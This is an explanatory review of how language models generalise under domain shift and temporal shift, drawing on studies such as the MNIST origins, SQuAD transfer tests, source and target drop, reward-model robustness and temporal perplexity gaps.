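# Domain shift and temporal shift in language models: generalisation to text from other sources and later times

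## Training distributions, test sets and the kinds of shift between them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each next word from the words before it. Developers train the model on a large collection of text, but people may then use it on text from sources the collection hardly covered, or on text written after training ended. Domain shift is a difference in source, as when a model trained mostly on news reports processes tweets or patients' records, and temporal shift is a difference in date, as when a model trained on text from 2019 processes text from 2024. Either can make a model less accurate than its published scores suggest, partly because of how researchers usually produce those scores.

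### Training, testing and the random split

Training usually has more than one stage. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text from a very broad collection, much of it from the web. This text needs no labels, because the next word is the correct answer. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, describes a newer practice that skips fine-tuning. The user states the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the weights don't change.

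To measure how well a model does a task, researchers keep some examples out of training, called the held-out test set, and score the model on those. For decades the usual way to make this set was to shuffle all the available examples and split them in two. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, give the textbook justification. If all examples are independent draws from one distribution (the probabilities with which different examples turn up), then the average error on the held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of the error on new ones. Shuffling makes the training and test sets similar to each other, but it doesn't make them similar to the examples that arrive once the model is in use.

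Two kinds of score recur in this research. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words w₁ to w_N it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

so a model that gave every actual next word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words at each step. Lower is better. In practice models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and perplexities per token and per word are not comparable.

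F1 suits tasks in which a system has to find things, such as the names of people in a news story. It combines precision (P, the share of the items the system marked that are correct) and recall (R, the share of the correct items that the system marked) as 2PR/(P + R). If a text contains 16 names and a system marks 10, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. In question answering, researchers often compute F1 from the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

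Both scores improved greatly on standard tests. Hupkes and colleagues report that on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English sentences, F1 for one kind of grammatical analysis rose from above 80% at the end of the 1990s to as much as 96%, and perplexity fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020. They also cite several studies in which models that scored very well on random splits did worse when the genre, the topic or the population of writers changed.

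### The handwriting data behind MNIST

One of the clearest cases of a shift between training and test data is a 1992 competition in reading handwritten characters, held by the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*). The training characters came from 2,100 Census field workers, and the test characters came from 500 high-school students who had filled in their forms as a short exercise in class. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel et al., 1995) reports that many competitors had error rates below 1% on held-out data from the training set but did much worse on the test. About half of the systems misread more than 5% of the students' digits, while a person who classified the first 10,000 of those digits misread 1.57%.

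After complaints that the two sets differed, the organisers took 500 writers from each group, trained a single classifier on one group's digits, and tested it on digits from both.

| Training digits from | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The top row shows a rise of about five percentage points, only part of which is due to the mismatch. Even a classifier trained on students misread 3.8% of students' digits, so roughly two of the five points reflect handwriting that is harder to read. The other three come from training on a different group of writers. Any drop in score on unfamiliar data may combine these two effects, and separating them here requires the bottom row.

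The bottom row also shows that the damage need not be the same in both directions. Training on students cost little when the test moved to Census workers, and Wilkinson and colleagues infer that the students' digits were the more general collection. Crossed sevens, for instance, were far more common among the students. One competitor, Kodak, added crossed sevens to its training data and cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% with that change alone. (Handwriting may not be the whole story. A different program had cut the characters out of the Census forms, and it failed on more of them, so some of the hardest Census digits may never have reached the training set.)

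The remedy was to mix digits written by Census workers and students. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes a training set with 30,000 digits from each group and a test set with 5,000 from each, with no writer in both sets. MNIST, which became one of the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning, was built to satisfy the assumption behind the random split. However, its single test score averages over two populations. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the test digits back to their writers and found that the Census workers' digits were comparatively clean and contributed little to the total error. The combined score also cannot show how a system trained only on Census workers' digits would perform on students' digits, which was the question that arose from the competition.

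### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for the correct output. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the probability that a given input turns up together with a given correct output. Test data are in-distribution when their joint distribution equals that of the training data, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Since

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

the difference can lie in which inputs turn up, in which outputs are correct for them, or in both.

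Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a classifier learns to tell praise from complaint in newspaper restaurant reviews and is then applied to social media posts. Sentences like "the soup was superb" become less common, and sentences like "that soup slaps" become more common. The slang sentence was always praise, but it hardly ever appeared in the training data. A model that had learned the task perfectly would lose no accuracy under this shift, but real models do because they have learned the task well only for inputs like their training examples.

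Label shift is easier to see with the joint distribution split the other way, as p(y) · p(x | y). The proportions of the correct outputs change, while the inputs that go with each output keep the same distribution. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used where only 10% is. Suppose the filter gives a message a 90% chance of being spam, which was correct for its training data. The message's wording is then nine times as likely in spam as in ordinary mail, but ordinary mail is now nine times as common, so the correct probability is 50%. The filter will therefore throw away too much good mail until someone corrects it for the new proportions, which is fairly easy if they are known. If every message were unmistakably spam or unmistakably not, no correction would be needed. The textbook chapter *Environment and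 Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, notes that when the input fully determines the label, the same change can satisfy the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct output. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" in Britain was Rishi Sunak on 4 July 2024 and Keir Starmer on 6 July, after a general election. More training on old examples would only make a model more confident in the old answer, and reweighting them could not produce the new one. The model needs new information, and even then it may retain the old answer alongside the new one.

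Whether two inputs count as the same depends on how much context they include. Hupkes and colleagues mention the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input also names the product, it no longer has two conflicting meanings, and at most a covariate shift remains. A date can likewise fix the answer to a question about the prime minister. The correct answer to "Who was prime minister on 4 July 2024?" does not change over time. But people seldom put dates in their questions, and a model given an undated question has to answer about the present, which its training data may not cover.

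The names for these shifts are less settled than their mathematical definitions. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most of the literature calls concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls it "semantic shift" and includes cases where the test data contain categories that were absent from training. A claim that models cope well with "label shift" may therefore refer to either of two very different abilities, coping with a change in the proportions of the labels or coping with a change in the correct answers.

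The three kinds of shift rarely occur alone. A change of domain can change the correct outputs as well as the inputs, as the mascara example shows, although researchers commonly treat it as a covariate shift. In next-word prediction, these two changes are hard to separate because the correct output is just more of the text. If the text changes, the probabilities of the next word given the previous ones usually change too. Hupkes and colleagues call it a full shift when both p(x) and p(y | x) change.

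### What "out of distribution" means for web-trained models

Data are out of distribution when they do not come from the same distribution as some reference set. For the handwriting systems, the obvious reference set was the single training set, which anyone could inspect. A current language model has at least two possible reference sets, the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, and the same test data can be out of distribution for one but not the other. Suppose developers pretrain a model on a large web crawl, fine-tune it on film reviews and test it on tweets. The tweets are out of distribution with respect to the reviews, but may not be with respect to the pretraining data. If the model does well, it may have generalised from reviews to tweets, or it may have drawn on tweets in its pretraining data, and the test score alone cannot show which. Earlier test data can serve as a third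 reference set when the aim is to compare this year's results with last year's.

A claim that test data are out-of-distribution is therefore incomplete without a named reference set. When that set is the pretraining data, it often cannot be identified with confidence, because many developers do not publish what they train on. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers suppose, without checking, that the test data differ from the training data. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, several of which aim to measure generalisation even though the training data of the models under test were not public. Even with full disclosure, the breadth of the training data would be a problem. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution data as blurred for models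 trained on such varied text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

One way round this is to train a model on data whose contents are known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain practically no typing errors. They then put typos into a chosen share of the words, making the stories out of distribution for this model to a degree they could control. They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary web-trained model, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that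 of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. These are large losses for such a small change, but it is less clear that the misspelt questions are out of distribution in the same sense, since the web is full of misspellings. A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the input was new to the model.

### Source and date

Web-trained models have one boundary in time that is easier to locate, the knowledge cutoff, after which their training data contain little or nothing. A text from well after the cutoff cannot have been in the pretraining data, however broad they were, although it may closely resemble text that was. The cutoff matters for nearly every use of a model. As Thomas and colleagues observe, much of the training text is years old before training begins, while the text that models receive in use often dates from after the cutoff. Randomly splitting old text into training and test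 sets does not reproduce that gap.

The cutoff also limits a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. A model with a 2023 cutoff could not have learned from its training data who won the British election of 2024. It may still answer correctly from a recent news report in the prompt, so a test that allows such documents measures something different from one that does not.

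Covariate, label and concept shift are defined by which part of p(x, y) has changed, whereas domain and temporal shift are defined by what caused the change, and either can cause any of the three. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* similarly treat change over time, and change between groups, as mostly "orthogonal" to the formal types. Over a year, new slang may appear, the share of spam may rise and a prime minister may be replaced. Moving from one website to another can also change the vocabulary, the proportions and, as in the mascara example, the correct answers. It is therefore worth establishing where any test text comes from and when it was written before interpreting a score on it.

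## Domain shift: text from a different source

### What counts as a domain

A domain is a body of related text, such as film reviews, legal contracts or the posts of one online community. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, list topic, style, genre, syntax, formality and medium as features that can distinguish a domain, and they acknowledge that the term has no clear and consistent definition. Formally, they treat a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y), so any two collections with different distributions are different domains. This definition is precise, but it lets researchers draw the boundaries wherever they like.

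Researchers have drawn the boundaries between domains in very different places. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, split restaurant reviews by cuisine and counted a move from American to Italian restaurants as a shift. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, moved from Wikipedia to Reddit and Amazon, which changes the platform, genre, topics and community of writers at once. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat unfamiliar subject matter, unfamiliar style and a different language as separate challenges. A claim that a model copes with domain shift could therefore refer to any of these changes.

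The people who label a dataset and the instructions they follow often change along with the text, which also makes the effect of the new text harder to isolate. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, give the example of programs that find names, which usually look for people and places in news stories but may look for chemicals and symptoms in biomedical text. Strictly, that is a change in the task, but a researcher who trains on one dataset and tests on another will often encounter some of this change along with the new text.

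Vocabulary is the most visible difference between domains, and style and length usually differ too. Shortcuts also change, though less visibly. These are features that happen to predict the label in one dataset but are unrelated to why the label is correct. In one widely used dataset, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Yang and colleagues report that the length of the second sentence partly predicted the label, because short ones tended to follow from the first and long ones tended to be neutral. A model can learn this pattern and score well on a random split, since the held-out examples share it. In text from elsewhere the pattern may be absent or reversed, and the model's accuracy then falls although the task hasn't changed.

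The correct output for a given input usually stays the same across domains. If a question asks for a fact stated in a passage, for example, the correct answer depends on the passage, not on its source. Domain shift is therefore mostly covariate shift, with exceptions like the mascara that "doesn't run". In most cases a single model could in principle do well in both domains, though training on only one of them may not produce that model.

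### A bound on error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an inequality that keeps these two matters apart. Call the domain with the labelled training data the source, S, and the domain where the model will be used the target, T. Let H be the set of models that training could produce, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target examples that a model h gets wrong. Then for every h in H,

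ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

The first term is the ordinary error on the source. The second, D, measures how far apart the inputs are, as seen by the models in H. Take any two of these models and find how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and how often on target inputs. D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair:

D = max over h₁, h₂ of | Pr_S[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − Pr_T[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] |.

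This term does not depend on labels. Some papers, such as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), define the divergence to be twice as large and write this term as half of it. The third term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single model in H can achieve. It is small when one model performs well on both domains.

*From Approximation to Emergence* sketches the short proof. Let h* be the model that achieves λ. On target text, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of D, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus D. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Therefore ε_T(h) is at most ε_S(h) + D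 + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ.

Consider again a classifier that separates praise from complaint, with newspaper reviews as the source and social media posts as the target. Suppose the sentences are distributed like this:

| Sentence | Newspapers | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, meant sincerely | 97% | 59% |
| Plain wording, meant sarcastically | 1% | 1% |
| Slang praise | 2% | 40% |

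Suppose also that the models in H can distinguish plain praise, plain complaint and slang, but cannot detect sarcasm. The best single model classifies plain wording by its literal meaning and slang as praise. Its only errors are on sarcasm, which give it a 1% error in each domain, so λ is 2%. A second model learned from newspapers to classify slang as complaint, but slang is rare there, so its source error is only 3%. Two models that differ only on slang disagree on 2% of newspaper sentences and 40% of social media sentences. If plain praise and plain complaints shrink in the same proportion, no other pair has a larger gap between the domains. D is therefore 38 points, and the bound is 3 + 38 + 2 = 43%. The second model's actual error on social media is 41%.

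So a model can do very badly in a new domain even when λ is close to zero. A small λ means that a good model for both domains exists, but the source data may contain too little evidence to identify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an extreme case. If the newspapers contained no slang, they would look the same whether the slang meant praise or insult. A model trained on them alone would have to be wrong on one of the two possible social networks, whatever the training method.

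A large λ is worse because, as Ben-David explains in a passage quoted by *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), no classifier then performs well on both domains, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. This happens when the same input needs different outputs in the two domains, for example because the labelling rules conflict or because facts have changed (the subject of a later section).

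The inequality has limited value as a forecast. The same survey points out that measuring λ usually takes some labelled target data, which the user lacks. Estimating D takes only unlabelled text, but *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that this is hard because it requires searching over all pairs of models. A large neural network can tell Wikipedia paragraphs from Amazon reviews nearly every time, and if H includes models that do so, D is close to 1 and the inequality holds trivially. The inequality is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. It also explains remedies that try to reduce D by giving the model internal representations in which the two domains look alike. Further pretraining on target-domain text can be seen as a looser attempt at the same thing. These remedies can backfire if the difference between the domains carries information about the correct label.

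### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues ran one of the cleanest experiments on a change of source. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), from 2016, consists of Wikipedia passages and questions that paid online workers wrote about them. Each answer is a stretch of text in the passage. Research groups compared their systems on the same test set for years, and by 2020 the best systems had F1 scores more than 40 points above the original baseline.

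The team repeated the original procedure on four sources: Wikipedia articles that SQuAD hadn't used, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the lengths of the passages to SQuAD's, hired workers through the same website, gave them nearly the same instructions, and cleaned the results in the same way. This gave between 7,900 and 10,100 questions per source. They then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard, unchanged, on all four sets. As a human baseline, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

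On the new Wikipedia questions, the systems scored on average only 1.5 points below their original F1, so years of competition on one test set had not inflated the scores much. The average loss was 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table gives F1 scores for three systems and the human baseline. BiDAF is an older design, while BERT and XLNet are pretrained transformers, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models.

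| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

The human scores on the Amazon set are best compared with those on the new Wikipedia set, which went through the same process. BERT-Large scored 10 points lower on Amazon than on the new Wikipedia set. People scored only 0.3 points lower, so the answers could still be found, at least by a careful reader.

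Miller and colleagues plotted each system's Amazon score against its SQuAD score, and the points fell close to a straight line with a slope of 1.36 (R² = 0.89). A system that was one point better on SQuAD was typically about 1.4 points better on Amazon. The slope was 1.19 for Reddit and 1.02 for the *New York Times*. In-distribution accuracy was therefore a good predictor of which system would do better elsewhere, and the stronger systems lost less. There were exceptions, such as the version of XLNet that ranked first on SQuAD, which lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times* while BERT lost about 2.

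More varied training data helped less reliably. The team also tested systems from a competition whose entrants had trained on six question-answering datasets. The best system was well above the line for Reddit and Amazon, but many others were no more robust than systems trained on SQuAD alone.

### Pretrained transformers and older models

In the same month, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether pretraining had made models more robust to a change of domain. They compared 13 models on seven datasets. They fine-tuned each model on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part, or fine-tuned it on one dataset and tested it on a similar one. The older models included simple models based on word counts and LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The newer ones were BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on more data.

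The contrast was large in several cases. One LSTM, trained on long film reviews by ordinary viewers, classified 89.9% of such reviews correctly but only 63.7% of short extracts from professional critics. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.0%. On the task of rating how similar two sentences are, the same type of LSTM fell from 75.7 to 38.3 (correlation with human ratings, times 100) when the sentences came from video captions instead of image captions, while RoBERTa didn't fall at all. Switching cuisines in restaurant reviews hardly affected the pretrained models. But RoBERTa dropped from 91.3 to 75.5 between two sources of news sentences, and BERT did badly when it switched from rating reviews of baby clothes to reviews of music.

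It is less clear which part of pretraining was responsible. BERT-Large was no more robust than the smaller BERT-Base. RoBERTa was more robust than either, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the word vectors used by some of the less robust older models were trained on about 840 billion tokens, against roughly 3 billion for BERT. Broad pretraining may also have already covered some of the "new" domains. The advantage of pretraining doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar input. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than older designs when the data were noisy.

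### Harder tests and different labelling rules

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that earlier studies commonly used shifts that weren't challenging enough, and they built a benchmark called BOSS from 20 datasets. Each of its five tasks has one dataset for training and three others as shifted test sets. In the toxicity task, for example, a model is trained on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and tested on ToxiGen, Implicit Hate and AdvCivil, an adversarial version of Civil Comments.

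According to the summary in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), models that did better in-distribution also tended to do better on the shifted sets, which agrees with the lines in the SQuAD study. Yuan and colleagues compared small fine-tuned models with five large language models. The fine-tuned models did clearly better on in-distribution examples if they had enough training data, but large models given a few worked examples in the prompt did better on the shifted sets.

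The toxicity sets also illustrate the main objection to this kind of evidence: the drop may have little to do with the source of the text. AdvCivil is an obvious case, because its comments derive from the training domain but were made harder to classify. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses parts of BOSS, describes its out-of-distribution data as challenging sets on which the trained model struggles. If researchers choose test sets because models fail on them, a large average drop is guaranteed and can't show how much an ordinary change of domain would lower performance.

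The other half of the objection concerns labelling rules. "Toxic" and "implicitly hateful" are different categories, and a model that has correctly learned one project's definition will score lower under another's. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about question answering, where datasets differ in who wrote the questions and how. Even human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and a dataset based on news articles.

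Their own study largely avoids the labelling problem, because the procedure was nearly the same for every source. Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out. They compared the four sets by type of answer, by how much the question's grammar differed from the passage's, and by the reasoning required, and found some differences. In samples of 192 questions, about 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon questions needed world knowledge to match the wording of the question to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. Adjusting for such differences accounted for only a small part of the drop. The steady human scores also suggest that difficulty was not the main cause, but questions that are easy for people may still be hard for models. No system in the main comparison had trained on Amazon passages, so nobody knew how high a model trained on them could have scored.

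### The source drop and the target drop

Calderon and colleagues supplied the missing comparison. Suppose a model scores 90 when it trains and is tested on domain A, and 75 when it trains on A and is tested on B. The usual conclusion is that the shift cost 15 points. But if the same model would have scored only 80 after training on B, then 10 of the 15 points reflect the difficulty of B, and training on the wrong domain cost 5. If it would have scored 70, training on A was actually better than training on B. They call the first comparison the source drop and the second the target drop:

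source drop = (score in the source domain) − (cross-domain score)

target drop = (score of a model trained and tested in the target domain) − (cross-domain score).

The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-domain scores, which the shift does not cause. The bottom row of the handwriting table allowed the same reasoning.

Some of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published allow the calculation, because they trained on each of two news sources in turn. These are BERT-Base's percentages of exactly correct answers to questions about articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*:

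| Training articles | Tested on CNN | Tested on *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| *Daily Mail* | 51.8 | 48.2 |

When BERT-Base is trained on CNN and tested on the *Daily Mail*, the source drop is 6.5 points but the target drop is only 1.5, because the *Daily Mail* questions were harder for BERT-Base whichever articles it had trained on. In the other direction, the score rises by 3.6 points, so the source drop alone would show no problem, yet the model still scores 1.4 points below one trained on CNN. The mismatch lowers the score by about the same amount in both directions. For RoBERTa the effect had nearly vanished, and the version trained on the *Daily Mail* did slightly better on CNN than the version trained on CNN.

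To see how common such cases are, Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each. They used every domain for both training and testing, and gave each domain in a task the same amount of training data. They aimed to vary only the topic. In question answering, for instance, they sorted SQuAD's passages into subjects such as history, geography and technology. With 18 models, this produced more than 14,000 shifts. The next table shows average F1 on four of the tasks for the best fine-tuned model and for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 received four worked examples in the prompt, from either the test domain or another.

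| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, other domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Sentiment about particular features of a product or service | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

Most of the average drops are small, but one is very large. In the third task, fine-tuning gave a large advantage that disappeared entirely when the domain changed. GPT-4 was steadier, as the large models in BOSS had been. But its shift was much milder, since only the four examples came from a different domain, its weights stayed the same, and its pretraining data may well have covered all the domains. In the third task, its worst source drop was 28.9 points and its worst target drop was 6.9, so the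 larger figure is mostly due to some domains being harder than others.

Differences in difficulty between domains explained much of the variation in the source drop. For fine-tuned models on the sentence-inference task, they accounted for 83% of the variance in the source drop and 6% of the variance in the target drop. Calderon and colleagues therefore prefer the target drop when only one of the two is available, and conclude that studies based on hard test sets have made domain shift look more severe than it typically is. The usual obstacle to computing a target drop is that it requires labelled training data from the target domain.

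Their results also limit what one can infer from the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlation is very strong in the SQuAD study, which compares different models on the same two domains. Calderon and colleagues hold the model constant and vary the pair of domains. The correlation between the source score and the cross-domain score is then weak, from −0.28 to 0.31 across the seven tasks for fine-tuned models. (This design would produce a slightly negative correlation by itself, because a model trained on an easy domain has that domain left out of its cross-domain tests.) In most tasks the cross-domain score correlated much more strongly with the in-domain score for the target. A leaderboard can therefore help someone choose between two models for Amazon reviews, but a model's SQuAD score of 93 is a poor guide to its score on them.

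The target drop accounts for differences in difficulty but not for differences in labelling rules. A model trained in the target domain learns the target's rules along with its vocabulary, so a clash between two sets of rules increases the target drop just as unfamiliar words do. In the bound, such a clash makes λ larger. Researchers can prevent this only through study design, either by keeping the annotation procedure the same, as Miller and colleagues did, or by dividing up a single dataset, as Calderon and colleagues did for most tasks. Calderon and colleagues' third task, however, merges several datasets from different years and projects, and it had by far the largest drops. Some of that loss may come from inconsistent annotation.

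### Reward models, wording and domain

Developers also use fine-tuning to build reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. A reward model has to score responses to prompts that its training data didn't cover, and its mistakes on those prompts affect the language model trained on its scores.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. An implicit reward model has no added layer, and its score depends on how much training has raised the response's probability. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs of better and worse responses. They then tested them separately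 on changes of wording and of domain. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
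| Maths | A second set of maths problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models trained on maths ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly but did barely better than chance on maths problems from another dataset, while the explicit models handled both almost perfectly. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is because implicit models depend more on the particular tokens in a response. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the preferred response, which can lower the score of a different response with the same meaning. In a simpler experiment, they trained models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, and then paraphrased all eight. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, and the implicit ones about 2%, far below chance. The paraphrasing is pure covariate shift, since it doesn't change which response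 is better.

Models that coped better with new wording did not cope better with new domains. The implicit models beat the explicit ones on maths and code after training on chat, but both kinds were close to guessing on chat and code after training on maths. The results for chat-trained models also show why the target drop is worth checking. The implicit models scored higher on maths and code (72.0%) than on chat, so their source drop is negative, but models trained on maths reached 97% on held-out maths problems. The comparison is rough because the 72.0% includes code, but it suggests that the chat-trained models fell well short of the accuracy possible on maths. These results may not hold for the far larger models that leading developers use.

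### Unfamiliar inputs inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of unfamiliar input inside the network. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the sparsity of the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. One measure of sparsity was the share of the sum of squares that came from the largest 10% of the numbers. In open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the representations became sparser when maths problems were harder, when multiple-choice questions had 15 or 20 options instead of 10, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, and when the input was longer. The effect is clear in averages over a dataset but noisy for single examples.

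These four comparisons vary difficulty, in Jin and colleagues' broad sense of the word, rather than the source of the text. They therefore have the same ambiguity as the hard test sets. To connect sparsity with unfamiliarity, the team trained small models from scratch on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, answered 81% of questions correctly on facts it had seen, 63% on new facts that followed from familiar combinations of rules, and 38% on out-of-distribution combinations. Across these three groups, the share held by the largest 10% of the numbers rose from 45.7% to 45.9% to 46.2%.

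The order is as predicted, but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models in the experiment showed no consistent trend. The team interprets the result to mean that representations spread over more of the numbers as a model masters a pattern, and that they have not fully spread for patterns it has rarely seen. If so, sparsity would be a sign of unfamiliarity in a model whose training data are known. In an ordinary web-trained model, a sparse representation could equally mean that the text came from an unfamiliar source or that the question was hard.

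## Temporal shift in the language itself

A newspaper's vocabulary can change from month to month even when its name, readers and house style stay the same for decades. A model trained on its old issues will then predict the new ones less well. Perplexity on later text measures this effect most directly, because pretraining trains a model to predict the next word.

### New words, changed frequencies and new associations

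Later text contains new words. "COVID-19", for example, first appeared in print in February 2020. A model trained on earlier text can still produce the word, because models build unfamiliar words out of smaller tokens, but it gives the sequence a very low probability.

More often, an existing word becomes more or less common. "Novichok", the name of a family of Soviet nerve agents, was obscure until March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. A model trained on text from before the attack would assign the word far too low a probability in later text, even if the word appeared in its training data.

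Familiar words can also appear in new combinations, a change that counting individual words would not reveal. Mike Pompeo ran the CIA until April 2018 and then became US secretary of state. Every word in "Secretary of State Mike Pompeo" was common in 2017, but a model trained on text from that year would predict "Rex Tillerson" after "Secretary of State".

### Two training sets of equal size

In 2021, researchers still usually tested language models on text from the same years as the training text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much better this made the models look. They used news articles from 2007 to 2019 (WMT), a larger set of news articles going back to 1969 (CustomNews), and abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv.

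For each collection they trained two copies of a transformer with 287 million parameters. The outdated model's training text ended in September 2017. The up-to-date model's training text ran to the end of 2019 but excluded the test articles. They dropped the oldest articles from it so that both models had the same amount of text. They scored both models on the same 24,000 articles, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019. The table gives perplexities per word.

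| | WMT | CustomNews | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date model | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |
| Outdated model | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Increase | 6.3% | 16.0% | 7.9% |

Some months have longer articles that are harder to predict. Comparing two models on the same text accounts for these differences in difficulty, as with the target drop in the previous section. The gap between the two models widened over the two years in all three collections.

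Articles from 2018 and 2019 made up 34.8% of the up-to-date model's training text for CustomNews, 14.5% for arXiv and 6.3% for WMT. The three increases follow the same order, which Lazaridou and colleagues attribute to these shares. A larger share of recent articles gives the up-to-date model a larger advantage even if the language is changing at the same speed, so the increases don't show that CustomNews changed faster than WMT.

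The team found the same pattern in pairs of test years earlier than 2018–2019, and in German news as well as English, with the outdated model's perplexity 15.2% higher on the German text. They also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, with end dates six months apart going back to September 2012. The further the training text was from the test period, the higher the perplexity.

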